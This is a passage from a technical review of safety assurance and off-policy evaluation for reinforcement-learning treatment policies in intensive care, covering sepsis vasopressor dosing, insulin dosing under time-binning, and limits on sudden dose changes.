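2. Three controls are meant to prevent a bad recommendation. Two concern the design of the model, and one of these is the new penalty. The other control is evaluation of the trained policy.
3. If these controls fail, the program recommends a sudden change.
4. The doctor can reject the recommendation, with the help of information about how the model works, and a nurse with concerns can go back to the doctor.
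5. If these barriers fail too, the patient receives the sudden change and may suffer very low or very high blood pressure, a stroke or a disturbed heart rhythm.

The diagram makes it easy to find a cause with no barrier, but it is less helpful for judging whether a barrier works. As evidence that doctors can interpret the advice, the team ranks the model's inputs by importance. They trained a random forest, a simpler kind of model, to imitate the policy's decisions, then shuffled each input to see how much it mattered. The SOFA score mattered most, followed by other sensible signs such as blood pressure, while sex and readmission mattered little.

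But the random forest predicted only whether the policy recommended any vasopressor. It treated levels 1 and 4 as the same answer, so it cannot explain why the policy jumped to the highest dose instead of starting with the lowest. The ranking also describes the data as a whole, while a doctor has to judge a recommendation for one patient. The ranking is reasonable evidence that the policy relies on medically relevant information, but it does little to show that a doctor would catch a sudden change, which neither paper tests.

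A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The York team set theirs out as a tree of claims, in which each claim rests on more specific ones below it. The branch for the cost function runs from top to bottom like this:

1. The risk of giving fluids and vasopressors in sepsis treatment is under control.
2. The risk of giving vasopressors is under control.
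3. The hazard of a sudden dose change is under control.
4. The barriers against this hazard are varied and effective.
5. The model meets its design requirements.
6. The cost function penalises hazardous behaviour, as R3 demands.
7. The evidence is the team's account of the cost function and its results.

The branch is clear enough for a critic to find its weakest link, the step from the evidence to claim 6. This clarity is one of the main benefits of a safety case. The team's account shows that they added a penalty, but not that it works, because they did not test it separately. Claim 4 has a similar problem, since an argument that several barriers are effective needs evidence for each of them.

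Jia's thesis improves on the argument in the 2021 paper, where the count of dose changes supports a general claim about evaluation. The thesis gives R0 its own claim and places the count directly beneath it, so a reviewer can compare the requirement with the figure of 170 patients without having to infer R0 from R1 to R5.

The intended readers include regulators and hospitals. When the York team published its analysis, England's National Health Service had two clinical safety standards for health IT, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for organisations that deploy the systems. Compliance required a safety case. The team took its severity scale from DCB0160 and rated a sudden dose change between "considerable" and "major". It also argued that such standards assume conventional software, whose behaviour programmers specify explicitly, and so do not suit a policy learned from data.

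Jia and colleagues present their work as a step to reduce risk before a pilot study and a clinical trial, and they expect the safety case to change as hospitals gain experience with the system. In the tree, they develop only one of the six vasopressor hazards and leave the other five, along with everything about intravenous fluids, for later. The hazards also affect one another, since a penalty on large dose changes could reduce the hazard of a sudden change but increase the hazard of a delay.

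## Testing the AI Clinician against four dangerous situations

In 2022, Festor and colleagues measured how often the AI Clinician recommended treatment that intensive care specialists consider plainly dangerous, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with very low blood pressure. It did so slightly less often than doctors. But the researchers judged each decision separately, so their test could not detect the sudden dose changes that the York team had counted in a related policy.

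### The AMLAS method

The researchers followed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems), a method from the University of York for building a safety case alongside a machine learning system. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

1. *Scoping*: decide which of the whole system's safety requirements the learned component must meet.
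2. *Safety requirements*: translate them into terms that developers can build and test.
3. *Data management*: set requirements for the data and check that the data meet them.
4. *Model learning*: train the model and test it during development.
5. *Verification*: check the finished model against the safety requirements.
6. *Deployment*: test the model inside the system that will use it.

Each stage adds evidence and a section of argument to the safety case. If the model fails a check, the developers may have to retrain it, find better data or rewrite a requirement.

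AMLAS focuses on supervised learning, in which a program learns from examples with known correct answers. *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and Picardi, 2025) illustrates AMLAS with a program that detects objects for a self-driving car. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that their guidance may also help with reinforcement learning, particularly with safety requirements and data.

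Festor and colleagues did not cover data management or deployment. Imperial College London's protocol *Passive evaluation in operational environment of the AI Clinician decision support system* describes a study closer to deployment, which would run the software in real time in four intensive care units.

Yan Jia, who led the York sepsis studies, also worked on this study. According to the University of York, she identified the AI Clinician's lack of fixed rules against obviously dangerous decisions as a potential hazard. The team's doctors then defined four such decisions, which involve giving too little or too much of each treatment.

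### The four situations

Two of the definitions use *central venous pressure*, the pressure in the large veins near the heart, as a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation. Both pressures in the table are in millimetres of mercury. Fluid balance is the fluid a patient has received minus the fluid lost.

| Dangerous decision | Patient's condition | Treatment | Data points with this condition | Unsafe decisions by doctors |
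|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated low pressure | Mean arterial pressure below 55 | No vasopressor and at most 20 millilitres of fluid an hour | 29,089 | 15,630 (54%) |
| Maximum vasopressor at high pressure | Mean arterial pressure above 95 | More than 0.65 micrograms per kilogram per minute | 118,869 | 2,986 (2.5%) |
| No fluid in a patient likely to be short of it | Mean arterial pressure of 55 or less, central venous pressure of 5 or less | No fluid | 661 | 356 (54%) |
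| Maximum fluid in an overloaded patient | Mean arterial pressure of 75 or more, central venous pressure of 15 or more, fluid balance above 10 litres | More than 240 millilitres an hour | 9,409 | 3,517 (37%) |

Jeter and colleagues had already raised the problem of untreated low blood pressure. Their own version of the AI Clinician recommended no treatment for one patient during several hours of low pressure. Komorowski and colleagues objected that this was a different model and a single hand-picked patient. They added that the patient's doctors had tolerated a pressure of 50 for more than ten hours, with little or no increase in vasopressor. A count over the whole database is much better evidence than either side's reading of one chart.

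### Slightly fewer unsafe decisions than doctors

The researchers applied the definitions to 984,269 data points from MIMIC-III.

| | Unsafe decisions | Share of all data points | Reduction compared with doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 21,489 | 2.18% | |
| Original AI Clinician | 20,079 | 2.04% | 6.6% |
| Retrained AI Clinician | 18,929 | 1.92% | 11.9% |

The original program made significantly fewer unsafe decisions than doctors in three of the four situations. In the fourth, giving no fluid to a patient likely to be short of it, the difference could have been due to chance. The statistical test treats every data point as independent, although many come from the same patient, so it probably overstates how certain the differences are.

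These are shares of time points, unlike the York figures, which are shares of patients. A patient whose pressure stays at 50 without treatment for ten time points is therefore counted ten times. The time points are probably an hour apart. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* gives the number of patients in the AI Clinician's training data as 17,083, and Komorowski and colleagues put the average stay at 14.4 four-hour steps, which makes about 246,000 steps. The 2022 study has almost exactly four times as many data points, as it would if they were hourly.

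The doctors' figures for the four situations add up to 22,489, exactly 1,000 more than the reported total of 21,489. Some decisions belong to two situations, so the total should be lower than the sum, but a difference of exactly 1,000 could also be a misprint. The reported percentages are consistent with the lower total.

In nearly three quarters of the doctors' unsafe decisions, they left low blood pressure untreated. The overall comparison therefore depends mostly on whether they were wrong to withhold treatment in those cases.

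### Adding a penalty to the reward

Festor and colleagues then retrained the program. They kept the original reward of +100 for survival and −100 for death at 90 days, and added a 30-point penalty each time one of the four types of unsafe decision appeared in the training records.

Suppose a patient has a pressure of 52 and receives no treatment, and the best action at the next step is worth 80. With a discount factor of 0.99, the Q-learning target for giving no treatment is 79.2 under the original reward and 49.2 with the penalty. If a low dose of vasopressor is worth 78, the original policy recommends no treatment and the retrained one recommends the low dose.

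The researchers chose the 30-point penalty by trial and error, and say a penalty of this size was necessary to change the policy. Survival is worth 200 points more than death, so one unsafe decision lowers the expected score as much as a 15-percentage-point rise in the risk of death. Yet retraining removed only 1,150 of the original policy's 20,079 unsafe decisions, or about 6%.

The effect may have been so small because of how the AI Clinician groups patients. If the retrained version kept the 750 groups of similar patients, it had to recommend the same treatment to everyone in a group, even though the unsafe decisions depend on each patient's blood pressure. Suppose doctors gave no treatment 100 times in one group, and the patient's pressure was below 55 in 10 of those cases. The average penalty for giving no treatment in that group is then 3 points instead of 30. If giving no treatment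 was better by more than 3 points before the penalty, the policy will still recommend it for everyone in the group, including patients with dangerously low pressure.

A penalty is also weaker than the fixed rules whose absence Jia had identified as a hazard. The program can still recommend an unsafe decision if the estimated benefit outweighs the penalty. A rule blocking the four types of unsafe decision would have removed all 18,929 that remained, but someone would have had to decide what the program should recommend instead.

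### Why the estimated values are hard to compare

Off-policy evaluation gave the original policy a median value of 99.5 and the retrained policy 90. Festor and colleagues concluded that the program had become safer with little loss of performance.

But the two values come from different rewards. The original policy's score depends only on survival, while the retrained policy's score also includes a deduction of 30 points for every unsafe decision. The difference of 9.5 points could therefore have very different causes:

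- If survival did not change at all, the retrained policy made about one unsafe decision for every three patients.
- If the retrained policy made no unsafe decisions, nearly five more patients in every 100 died.

These figures do not account for discounting, and both causes may have contributed. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that a harsher reward should lower the estimated value. Scoring both policies on survival alone would show whether retraining had reduced the expected benefit to patients.

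The estimated values are also hard to believe. Without discounting, 99.5 would mean that 399 out of 400 patients survive, although 22.5% of the patients in the AI Clinician's original data died. The doctors' policy had a value of 0, which would mean that half of their patients died. A mortality of 22.5% corresponds to about 55, close to the 56.9 in the 2018 paper. The claim that making the policy safer barely reduced its performance therefore has weak support, but the counts of unsafe decisions do not depend on these estimates.

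### Were the doctors' decisions really unsafe?

Festor and colleagues give several reasons why a decision could meet one of their definitions of unsafe and still be right for the patient. They tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but some patients at the end of life probably remained. If a doctor and a family agree to stop vasopressors, the study counts the resulting low blood pressure without treatment as an unsafe decision. The program has no data on the agreement, so it may recommend vasopressors and appear safer than the doctor. Such cases could also have distorted what the program learned.

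In other patients, doctors may have chosen unusual treatment deliberately. For example, the arteries that supply the brain can narrow after bleeding around it, and doctors may use vasopressors to keep blood pressure unusually high.

The original policy made 1,410 fewer unsafe decisions than doctors did. That advantage would disappear if doctors had good reasons for 9% of their 15,630 decisions to leave low blood pressure untreated, and the policy recommended treatment in those cases.

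To see which patients were involved, the researchers trained another model to predict when doctors would make an unsafe decision. Doctors were more likely to leave low blood pressure untreated in patients who had low SOFA scores and low lactate and were not sedated. This suggests that doctors often tolerated low pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. Giving the maximum vasopressor dose at high pressure looks more like error. These patients tended to be sicker, and the researchers suggest that some may have needed a high dose earlier and stayed on it by mistake.

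The thresholds are also disputable, because doctors have no agreed limits for low or high blood pressure in sepsis. Habli and colleagues note that a single target for all patients increasingly looks inappropriate, and Komorowski and colleagues cite trials in which different targets led to similar mortality. To allow for this, Festor and colleagues repeated their comparison with a range of blood pressure limits, and the program still did better in the same three situations. This is a good answer to the charge that they picked convenient limits, but it does not address the problem with central venous pressure, which they admit is a poor guide to whether a patient needs fluid.

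*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* raises the more general objection that nobody knows the right treatment for each patient with sepsis, so a dose that most doctors would call too high or too low might be best for some. Festor and colleagues did not test whether patients did worse after the decisions they defined as unsafe. Their definitions are therefore expert opinion about extreme cases, which is a reasonable basis for a first safety check but does not show how much harm the program would prevent.

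### Dose changes that pass all four tests

Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 70 at six successive steps. One policy recommends a vasopressor dose of 0.13 every time, while another alternates between 0 and 0.8. Neither makes an unsafe decision by the 2022 definitions, because two of the four apply only at a pressure of 55 or lower, one only at 75 or higher, and one only above 95. At 70, any sequence of doses of either treatment passes the test.

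At most 158,028 of the 984,269 data points met any of the four conditions, and the number is lower if some met more than one. In the other data points, at least 84% of the total, no recommendation could have counted as unsafe.

If staff followed the alternating policy, the patient's blood pressure might swing between 100 on the maximum vasopressor dose and 50 without the drug. Stopping the drug at 100 would pass the high-pressure test, which rules out only the maximum dose. Restarting it at the maximum dose at 50 would pass the low-pressure test, which rules out only withholding treatment. A policy that always stopped the drug when pressure was extremely high and gave the maximum dose when it was extremely low would therefore score perfectly on both tests, even if its own dose changes were causing the swings.

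The limitation comes from the form of the test. If U is the set of unsafe combinations of state and action, the number of unsafe decisions is

number of steps t for which (sₜ, aₜ) is in U

All three totals count each step separately, so shuffling the 984,269 data points would leave them unchanged. It would change the York measure, which compares each dose with the previous one. The definition of fluid overload does include some history through fluid balance, but that history is what doctors gave, not what the program recommended earlier.

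The 30-point penalty has the same limitation, since it applies to the same four decisions. The retrained policy recommended low doses of vasopressor more often than the original. This might have made its dose changes smaller, or made it start and stop the drug more often. Festor and colleagues don't report a count of dose changes that would show which happened.

Imrie, Stefanakos and colleagues (2025) address this problem in *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components*, a later paper on AMLAS. They argue that the original method does not directly fit reinforcement learning because developers usually do not know in advance which action is safe in each state. They recommend examining whole sequences of steps instead of judging each state and action separately.

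Their example is a simulated delivery vehicle that may spend no more than 20 time steps of a journey in unsafe zones. A single step in a zone is acceptable, so a violation can be detected only by counting steps over the whole journey. The vehicle averaged 15.5 steps in the zones in ordinary tests but 23.5 when it started close to an obstacle, and the researchers judged that it had failed the requirement. This is a single simulated example, but the same reasoning applies to a drug dose, which may be acceptable at every step and still change too abruptly.

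The favourable result for the AI Clinician does not contradict the unfavourable York result, because the two studies tested different policies and measured different things. A policy can pass every test of single decisions and still jump between no drug and the highest dose. It can also fail those tests without ever changing the dose, if it leaves a patient with a pressure of 50 untreated. Applying both measures to both policies would give a fuller comparison. Researchers could also add the previous dose to the patient's state and count a jump from no vasopressor to the maximum as a fifth unsafe decision, with exceptions for emergencies.

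## An insulin policy in a simulated trial, and the limits of testing on past records

In a simulated trial of insulin dosing from February 2026, every policy trained on four-hour time bins did worse than the policy that had generated the training data. Off-policy evaluation had predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than these policies achieved. The trial revealed this error because the policies could set doses in the simulator and have their results measured directly. The estimated values of the sepsis policies have not been checked this way.

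### Giving more weight to patients who match

The form of off-policy evaluation that gives more weight to patients whose doctors happened to agree with the policy is called *importance weighting*. Each patient's weight is

w = product over all steps of π(aₜ | sₜ) / b(aₜ | sₜ)

- π(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that the new policy would give the dose that the patient received at step t.
- b(aₜ | sₜ) is the probability that doctors would give that dose in that state, which researchers estimate from the records.

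The policy's estimated value is the average of w × R over all patients, where R is the patient's total reward. The sepsis policies recommend only one action in each state, so π is 1 for that action and 0 for every other. So if the doctor did something else at even one step, the patient's weight is zero.

The invented example below has ten patients with three steps each. Survival earns +100 and death −100.

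| Patient | Probability that doctors give the recommended dose at each step | Did this patient receive it every time? | Weight | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.8, 0.5, 0.5 | Yes | 5 | Survived |
| B | 0.5, 0.5, 0.4 | Yes | 10 | Survived |
| C | 0.5, 0.2, 0.1 | Yes | 100 | Died |
| D to J | Various | No | 0 | Five survived, two died |

The estimated value is (500 + 1,000 − 10,000) / 10, or −850, which is impossible on a scale from −100 to +100. Researchers therefore usually prefer *weighted importance sampling*, which divides by the sum of the weights, 115, instead of the number of patients. This gives about −74, equivalent to 87% of patients dying. If patient C had survived, that change alone would have raised the estimate to +100, equivalent to no deaths.

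Patient C has such a large weight because doctors rarely gave that sequence of doses. The evaluation of a policy that jumps between no drug and the highest dose depends on patients like C. In the York test data, only 57 of 2,160 patients had such a jump, and many of them would have a weight of zero because their doctors departed from the policy at another step. The evaluation therefore has the least evidence about the policy's most abrupt recommendations.

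### Effective sample size

The *effective sample size* estimates how many equally weighted patients would give an equally precise result:

effective sample size = (sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights)

If all the weights are equal, the effective sample size is the number of patients. In the example it is 115² / (5² + 10² + 100²), or about 1.3, so the ten patients provide little more information than one.

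The longer the stay, the fewer patients receive the recommended treatment at every step. If a patient has 13 steps and the doctor gives the recommended treatment with a probability of 70% at each, about 1% of patients match throughout. At 50%, one in 8,192 do. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), including Komorowski and Celi from the original sepsis systems, studied sepsis records that averaged 13 steps.

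They tried four versions of importance weighting on policies for 19,275 patients, using 50 random splits of the data. The versions that did not divide by the sum of the weights gave estimates that varied by many orders of magnitude more than the possible range of ±100. The other versions gave believable values, but could not reliably distinguish the learned policy from the doctors' policy, random doses or no treatment. One version, which used a fitted model to steady the estimates, seemed to favour the learned policy, but the advantage disappeared in a version without the model.

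Having more patients does not necessarily solve this problem. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) evaluated a policy for drugs that prevent blood clots after a stroke, using 44,894 patients. The effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21% of the patients, which is below the 10% minimum in a common rule of thumb. The largest weight was 9.8 × 10¹⁴.

Weighted importance sampling remains a standard method. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) used it to compare a program's advice with doctors' treatment in 6,928 patients, and calculated the margin of error by redrawing the sample 10,000 times. Redrawing shows how much the result depends on which patients were in the sample, but it cannot correct for information missing from the records, such as a doctor's reason for giving a large dose.

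### High values from a handful of patients

In Sun and Tang's November 2025 study of time-step size, candidate policies with small effective sample sizes had estimated values close to 100, and the values fell as the sample size rose. Survival earned 100 points and death none, so the value is roughly the percentage of patients who survive. The doctors' policy scored 94.09, in line with a mortality of 5.9%. Someone who picked the policy with the highest value would tend to pick one that hardly any patients had followed.

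One policy had a value of 96.88 and an effective sample size of 2.19, from a test group of roughly 2,750 intensive care stays. Sun and Tang flagged this result as poorly supported. They had set a minimum effective sample size for each bin length to avoid choosing such policies, but they picked these minimums by hand because the field has no accepted standard.

They also altered each policy slightly for the evaluation, so that it followed its own recommendation 90% of the time and otherwise imitated the doctors. A mismatch then multiplies a patient's weight by 0.1 instead of reducing it to zero, which keeps more patients in the calculation. However, the resulting value is for the blended policy, which is a little closer to ordinary practice than the one a hospital would use.

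These estimates give fairly weak support to the finding, based on them, that policies with one- and two-hour bins did best in one of the two training set-ups. Sun and Tang evaluated 32 combinations of policy and test data by weighted importance sampling, and in 29 of them the 95% confidence interval includes the doctors' 94.09. The study is better evidence that bin length affects the evaluation itself. In the data they used to choose policies, effective sample sizes reached only about 80 with one-hour bins but more than 350 with eight-hour bins, because longer bins leave fewer steps at which a policy and a doctor can differ. Longer bins can therefore make an estimate look more reliable while hiding more of the rapid changes in a patient's condition and dose.

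Other choices in the set-up also affect the results. Luo, Pan and colleagues (2024) ran more than 17,000 evaluation experiments on a public sepsis dataset and found that an algorithm's performance could vary significantly with the evaluation measure and how they defined the problem. Gottesman and colleagues sorted patients into 100 groups and learned a policy from them, then repeated the process from different random starting points. The new policies chose the same treatment as the first one only 26% of the time.

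### Fitted Q-evaluation

*Fitted Q-evaluation* avoids the need for whole stays that match. It works much like Q-learning, but estimates the value of a fixed policy instead of searching for a better one. For each recorded step, the target is

r + γ Q(s′, π(s′))

where π(s′) is the dose that the policy would give in the next state. Q-learning would use the best-looking dose there. If the step earned −0.5, γ is 0.99 and the policy's next dose has an estimated value of 6, the target is −0.5 + 0.99 × 6, or 5.44. After many corrections, the average Q-value of the policy's doses at the start of each stay is the policy's estimated value.

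The evaluation uses every recorded step, even if the doctor departed from the policy at the next one. But if doctors almost never gave the policy's dose in the next state, the network has to extrapolate that dose's value from other doses and other patients, and the result becomes part of the target. Overestimates can therefore distort the evaluation as well as the training. Evaluating a policy that often jumps to the highest dose would require many such extrapolations.

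The margin of error does not reveal these mistakes. Sun and Tang also used fitted Q-evaluation, and many of their intervals are less than half a point wide. One policy's estimate, 94.38, falls outside its own interval of 94.69 to 94.90.

A related approach is to fit a model of how patients respond to treatment and simulate the policy on it, much as the York team did to score its sepsis policies. *EHR-MPC* (2026), a sepsis study that used both approaches, notes that importance weighting gives unstable estimates when the policy differs greatly from doctors' practice, while simulation depends on the model's accuracy. Gottesman and colleagues found their model far too optimistic. It gave the learned policy a value of about 70, but with their discount factor of 0.95 and an average of 13 steps, a policy that saved every patient would score only about 51. To reach 70, it would also have to get patients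 out of intensive care in about half the usual time.

### How time bins reverse cause and effect

All these methods assume that the records show events in the right order. *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*, the February 2026 study, tested that assumption on insulin. Thomas Frost, Hrisheekesh Vaidya and Steve Harris of University College London took the records of 12,238 intensive care patients on insulin infusions from MIMIC-IV. They looked for pairs of events in which staff had apparently reacted to a glucose measurement:

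- In 39,342 pairs, glucose was above 10 millimoles per litre and staff then raised the insulin rate, typically 14 minutes later.
- In 2,049 pairs, glucose was below 3.9 and staff then lowered or stopped the insulin, typically 8 minutes later.

The researchers then merged the records into bins of one to four hours. They paired the insulin in each bin with the glucose measurements from the previous bin, which is the recommended way to avoid mistaking a measurement taken after a treatment for the reason it was given.

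Suppose a nurse measures a glucose of 14 at 2.10 p.m. and raises the insulin at 2.24 p.m. With four-hour bins, both events fall in the same bin, from noon to 4 p.m. The program receives the morning's average glucose, perhaps 8, as the patient's state, the higher insulin rate as the action, and the afternoon's high glucose as the result. In this record, the nurse seems to have raised the insulin for no reason, and the glucose seems to have risen in response.

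This reversal affected more than 70% of the pairs even with one-hour bins, and longer bins made it more common. That is roughly the rate to expect from the timing. Two events 14 minutes apart have a 46/60, or 77%, chance of falling in the same one-hour bin and a 94% chance of falling in the same four-hour bin.

Pairing measurements with doses from the same bin avoids the reversal but causes the opposite error. If a patient's blood pressure falls at 1 p.m. and norepinephrine restores it by 2 p.m., the bin may contain a high dose and a nearly normal average pressure. A program could then learn that doctors give high doses to patients who do not seem to need them.

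Averaging also hides extremes. Glucose readings of 3 and 12 are both outside the normal range, but their average, 7.5, is within it. If a patient receives no insulin for two hours and 8 units an hour for the next two, the bin shows a steady 4 units an hour, so averaging can hide a sudden change in dose. The bins in the sepsis studies can have the opposite effect and make a gradual change look sudden.

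### The simulated trial

To find out how much this affects a policy, Frost, Vaidya and Harris used the UVA/Padova simulator, a model of people with type 1 diabetes. The US Food and Drug Administration accepts simulator tests in place of animal studies before human trials of automatic insulin systems. The researchers split 30 virtual patients (10 adults, 10 adolescents and 10 children) into 18 for training, 6 for tuning and 6 for the final test.

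Each simulation lasts up to 48 hours. The program receives the patient's glucose, the current insulin rate, the time of day and any recent carbohydrate intake, and then sets a new insulin rate. The rate stays in force for a random interval between ten minutes and two hours, since staff in a hospital do not make decisions on a fixed schedule. The reward depends on a measure of risk, g, calculated from the glucose level x in milligrams per decilitre:

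g(x) = 15.09 × ((ln x)^1.084 − 5.381)²

The reward is 10 × (5.1 − g) if g is below 5.1, and 5.1 − g otherwise. It is positive when glucose is between about 3.9 and 10 millimoles per litre. It is about +51 at the ideal level of 6.2 and about −10 at 2.8, which is dangerously low, so one ten-minute step at the ideal level offsets five at 2.8. If a patient's glucose falls below 0.6 or rises above 33.3, the policy receives a penalty of 10,000 and the simulation ends. The reward does not depend on the size of dose changes, so the policies in the trial are unconstrained in the same sense as the original sepsis policies.

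The researchers trained a program that could practise freely in the simulator. They stopped at a version with about 70–80% of the program's best performance, to represent a competent doctor with room for improvement. This baseline policy treated the virtual patients and produced 10 million recorded steps. The researchers kept one copy of the records with the original timing and merged others into two-hour and four-hour bins. In another copy, they treated every ten minutes as a separate decision, even when the rate had continued unchanged.

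They then trained three offline algorithms on each version:

- *Behavioural cloning* imitates the recorded doses and ignores the reward.
- *Implicit Q-learning* estimates values only from doses in the records and then favours the better ones.
- *Conservative Q-learning* lowers the estimated value of doses that are rare in the records.

The team trained each combination 50 times from different random starts, then let the resulting policies treat the six test patients.

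With the original timing, both forms of Q-learning clearly beat the baseline. With four-hour bins, all three algorithms did worse than the baseline, and up to 60% worse than policies trained on the original records. With two-hour bins, the results fell in between, but none beat the baseline. When the researchers treated every ten minutes as a decision, only implicit Q-learning beat the baseline, and it did so modestly.

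Behavioural cloning gives the clearest clue to the cause. When it learned from binned records, nearly all of its simulations ended early because glucose became extremely low or high. It does not maximise anything, so a badly chosen reward or overestimated doses cannot explain this failure. The cause must be the merging of records into bins, or the difference in timing between the binned records and the test.

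### An evaluation that repeated the error

The researchers used fitted Q-evaluation to predict how each policy would perform. For the two forms of Q-learning, the predictions were reasonably accurate with the original timing and with ten-minute decisions. With binned records, the evaluation predicted large improvements for policies that at best matched the baseline.

This probably happened because the policy and its evaluation learned from the same distorted records. If binning makes a dose appear to lower glucose when it does not, the policy chooses that dose and the evaluation gives that choice a high score. Testing on new patients would not help if their records were binned in the same way. Implicit and conservative Q-learning are both designed to stay close to the doses in the records, but that did not prevent the error either.

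The study is a limited guide to hospital care. Its virtual patients have diabetes but no critical illness, and the program receives only four pieces of information about them. Hospital staff act sooner when a patient gets worse, whereas the simulator sets the time between actions at random. Frost, Vaidya and Harris acknowledge that these simplifications may make binning look more harmful than it would be elsewhere. They found a similar pattern in a simple maze game with lava pits, which suggests that the problem is not limited to insulin, although the game resembles intensive care even less than the simulator does.

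The researchers tested their policies with decisions at intervals of ten minutes to two hours, and in a second version with a decision every ten minutes. They did not test a program that gives advice exactly every four hours, as the original sepsis systems would. Such a program might do better than the trial suggests because the timing of its decisions would match its training, but the order of events in its training records would still be reversed.

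### How fifty studies tested their policies

Frost, Vaidya and Harris also reviewed 50 studies from 2016 to 2026 that applied offline reinforcement learning to health care. Of these, 43 used records resampled into regular intervals. Of the other seven, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were evenly spaced, and only one took the actual intervals into account.

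| How the researchers tested the policy | Studies |
|---|---|
| Past records only | 45 |
| Simulator | 2 |
| Prospective trial in people | 3 |

The three human trials concerned type 2 diabetes, brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease, and incontinence after prostate surgery. All the sepsis studies in the review used only past records. The review does not explain how it selected the 50 studies, so the proportions may not hold for the whole field. But for a large majority of the policies it covers, the only evidence of benefit comes from the kind of evaluation that failed in the simulated trial, and usually from resampled data.

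### Insulin records with their original timing

Four months later, *Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) introduced a dataset that keeps the real intervals between decisions. It contains 376,310 decisions for 12,209 intensive care patients from MIMIC-IV. Each glucose measurement counts as a decision, because that is when a nurse would be most likely to ask a program for advice. For each decision, the researchers recorded whether staff kept the insulin rate, changed it or stopped the infusion, in a window from five minutes before the measurement to at most thirty minutes after it.

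They trained implicit and conservative Q-learning in two ways. One discounts later rewards by a factor of 0.95 per decision, however much time passes between decisions. The other discounts by a factor of 0.999 per minute, so a reward an hour later counts for 94% of its value and one four hours later for 79%. The resulting policies had different estimated values, although the records were identical. Implicit Q-learning with per-minute discounting had the highest estimated value.

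All the Q-learning policies had higher estimated values than the doctors, but nobody can check these estimates directly, as they could in the simulator. Frost and Harris found that fitted Q-evaluation closely predicted the actual returns of the doctors' own decisions. This gives some reassurance about the method on familiar doses, but much less about its estimates for a policy that chooses different ones. They acknowledge that the evaluation can be wrong about doses outside the data, and that the records omit things staff see at the bedside.

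The dataset also affects how abrupt a policy can be. Frost and Harris removed changes of more than 5.5 units an hour as outliers, to keep programs within a safer range. Their policies can raise or lower the rate by at most 5 units an hour at a time, but they can also stop the infusion, whatever its current rate. A policy could therefore take a patient from 12 units an hour straight to none, or alternate between raising and lowering the rate by 5 units. Because the largest changes were removed, the remaining records cannot be used to evaluate whether a rapid increase would help a patient in an emergency.

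### What a high value means for sudden dose changes

A high estimated value suggests that a policy's doses, including any jumps, would not greatly increase the number of deaths, provided that the effective sample size is large, the records preserve the order of events and the state includes what doctors were responding to. The policy can still make many jumps, because the formulas for importance weighting and fitted Q-evaluation contain no term for the difference between consecutive doses. A dose change can affect the estimated value only through the reward. The original York policy had both a higher estimated value and far more jumps than the modified one.

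Even a fatal effect could easily go unnoticed. Suppose 35% of patients have a jump in dose, and a jump raises the risk of death by one percentage point. Overall mortality then rises by 0.35 points, or 3.5 extra deaths per 1,000 patients, which would lower the policy's value by 0.35 on Sun and Tang's scale. Few policies in their study have an interval that lies above the doctors' value, and one of those intervals runs from 94.12 to 97.98, a width about eleven times that drop.

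Researchers therefore need to measure separately how abruptly a policy changes doses. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found in experiments that a treatment policy's effectiveness and its safety over the whole course of treatment do not necessarily improve together. *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) argues that standard measures, including fitted Q-evaluation, cannot detect whether a policy follows clinical principles. It proposes changing a patient's measurements in a controlled way and comparing the policy's response with the sepsis guidelines.

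The same idea could test for sudden dose changes. Researchers could lower a patient's recorded blood pressure by one millimetre of mercury and check whether the recommended vasopressor dose goes from none to the maximum. This test would need no outcome data, so a shortage of matching patients would not matter, but it could not show whether a jump in dose would harm anyone.

A simulator could show both. Unlike the York count, a count of large dose changes in the insulin trial would describe treatment that the virtual patients actually received, because the policies set every dose. Frost, Vaidya and Harris report glucose control and early endings but not dose changes. Their code and data are public, so other researchers could count the changes and check whether training on four-hour bins also makes insulin dosing more abrupt.

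## Three ways to limit dose changes: a heart pump, a dose filter and a narrower decision

Developers can limit dose changes while a policy is learning, after it has made a recommendation, or by restricting what it can choose. Suppose a patient is receiving no norepinephrine and an unconstrained policy would recommend 0.786 micrograms per kilogram per minute. A penalty during training lowers the estimated value of such jumps, so the policy recommends them less often. A *runtime filter* checks each recommendation before anyone sees or carries it out, and replaces the 0.786 with a smaller dose. If the policy can only raise the dose by 0.1, hold it or lower it by 0.1, it cannot recommend such a jump.

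### A heart pump with eight levels

*Guardian-regularized Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning for Smart Weaning of Mechanical Circulatory Devices* (Tumay, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for large changes when training a policy that weans patients off a heart pump. The pump moves blood from the heart's left ventricle into the aorta, the body's main artery. The patients have cardiogenic shock, in which the heart cannot pump enough blood for the organs. It has historically killed 50–80% of those who develop it.

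The pump has eight levels, P2 to P9. At each level the motor runs at a constant speed, and higher levels move more blood. The manufacturer suggests lowering the pump by two levels at a time, for example from P8 to P6, and checking the patient for signs of deterioration after each reduction. Otherwise doctors decide the pace, and practice varies greatly between teams.

The researchers had records of 379 patients, with an average length of 65.5 hours. The policy receives 12 measurements from the past hour, at ten-minute intervals, and chooses a level for the next hour. The measurements include pump speed, so the policy can distinguish a drop from P9 to P4 from another hour at P4. The reward for each hour is

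physiological reward − λ₁ × change penalty + λ₂ × weaning score

- The physiological reward depends on blood pressure, heart rate and pulsatility, which is how much the pressure varies with each heartbeat. It ranges from −2 to +2.
- The *action-change penalty* is the number of levels between one hour's setting and the next if that number is more than two. Otherwise it is zero.
- The weaning score rewards a reduction of one or two levels in a stable patient and penalises an increase.
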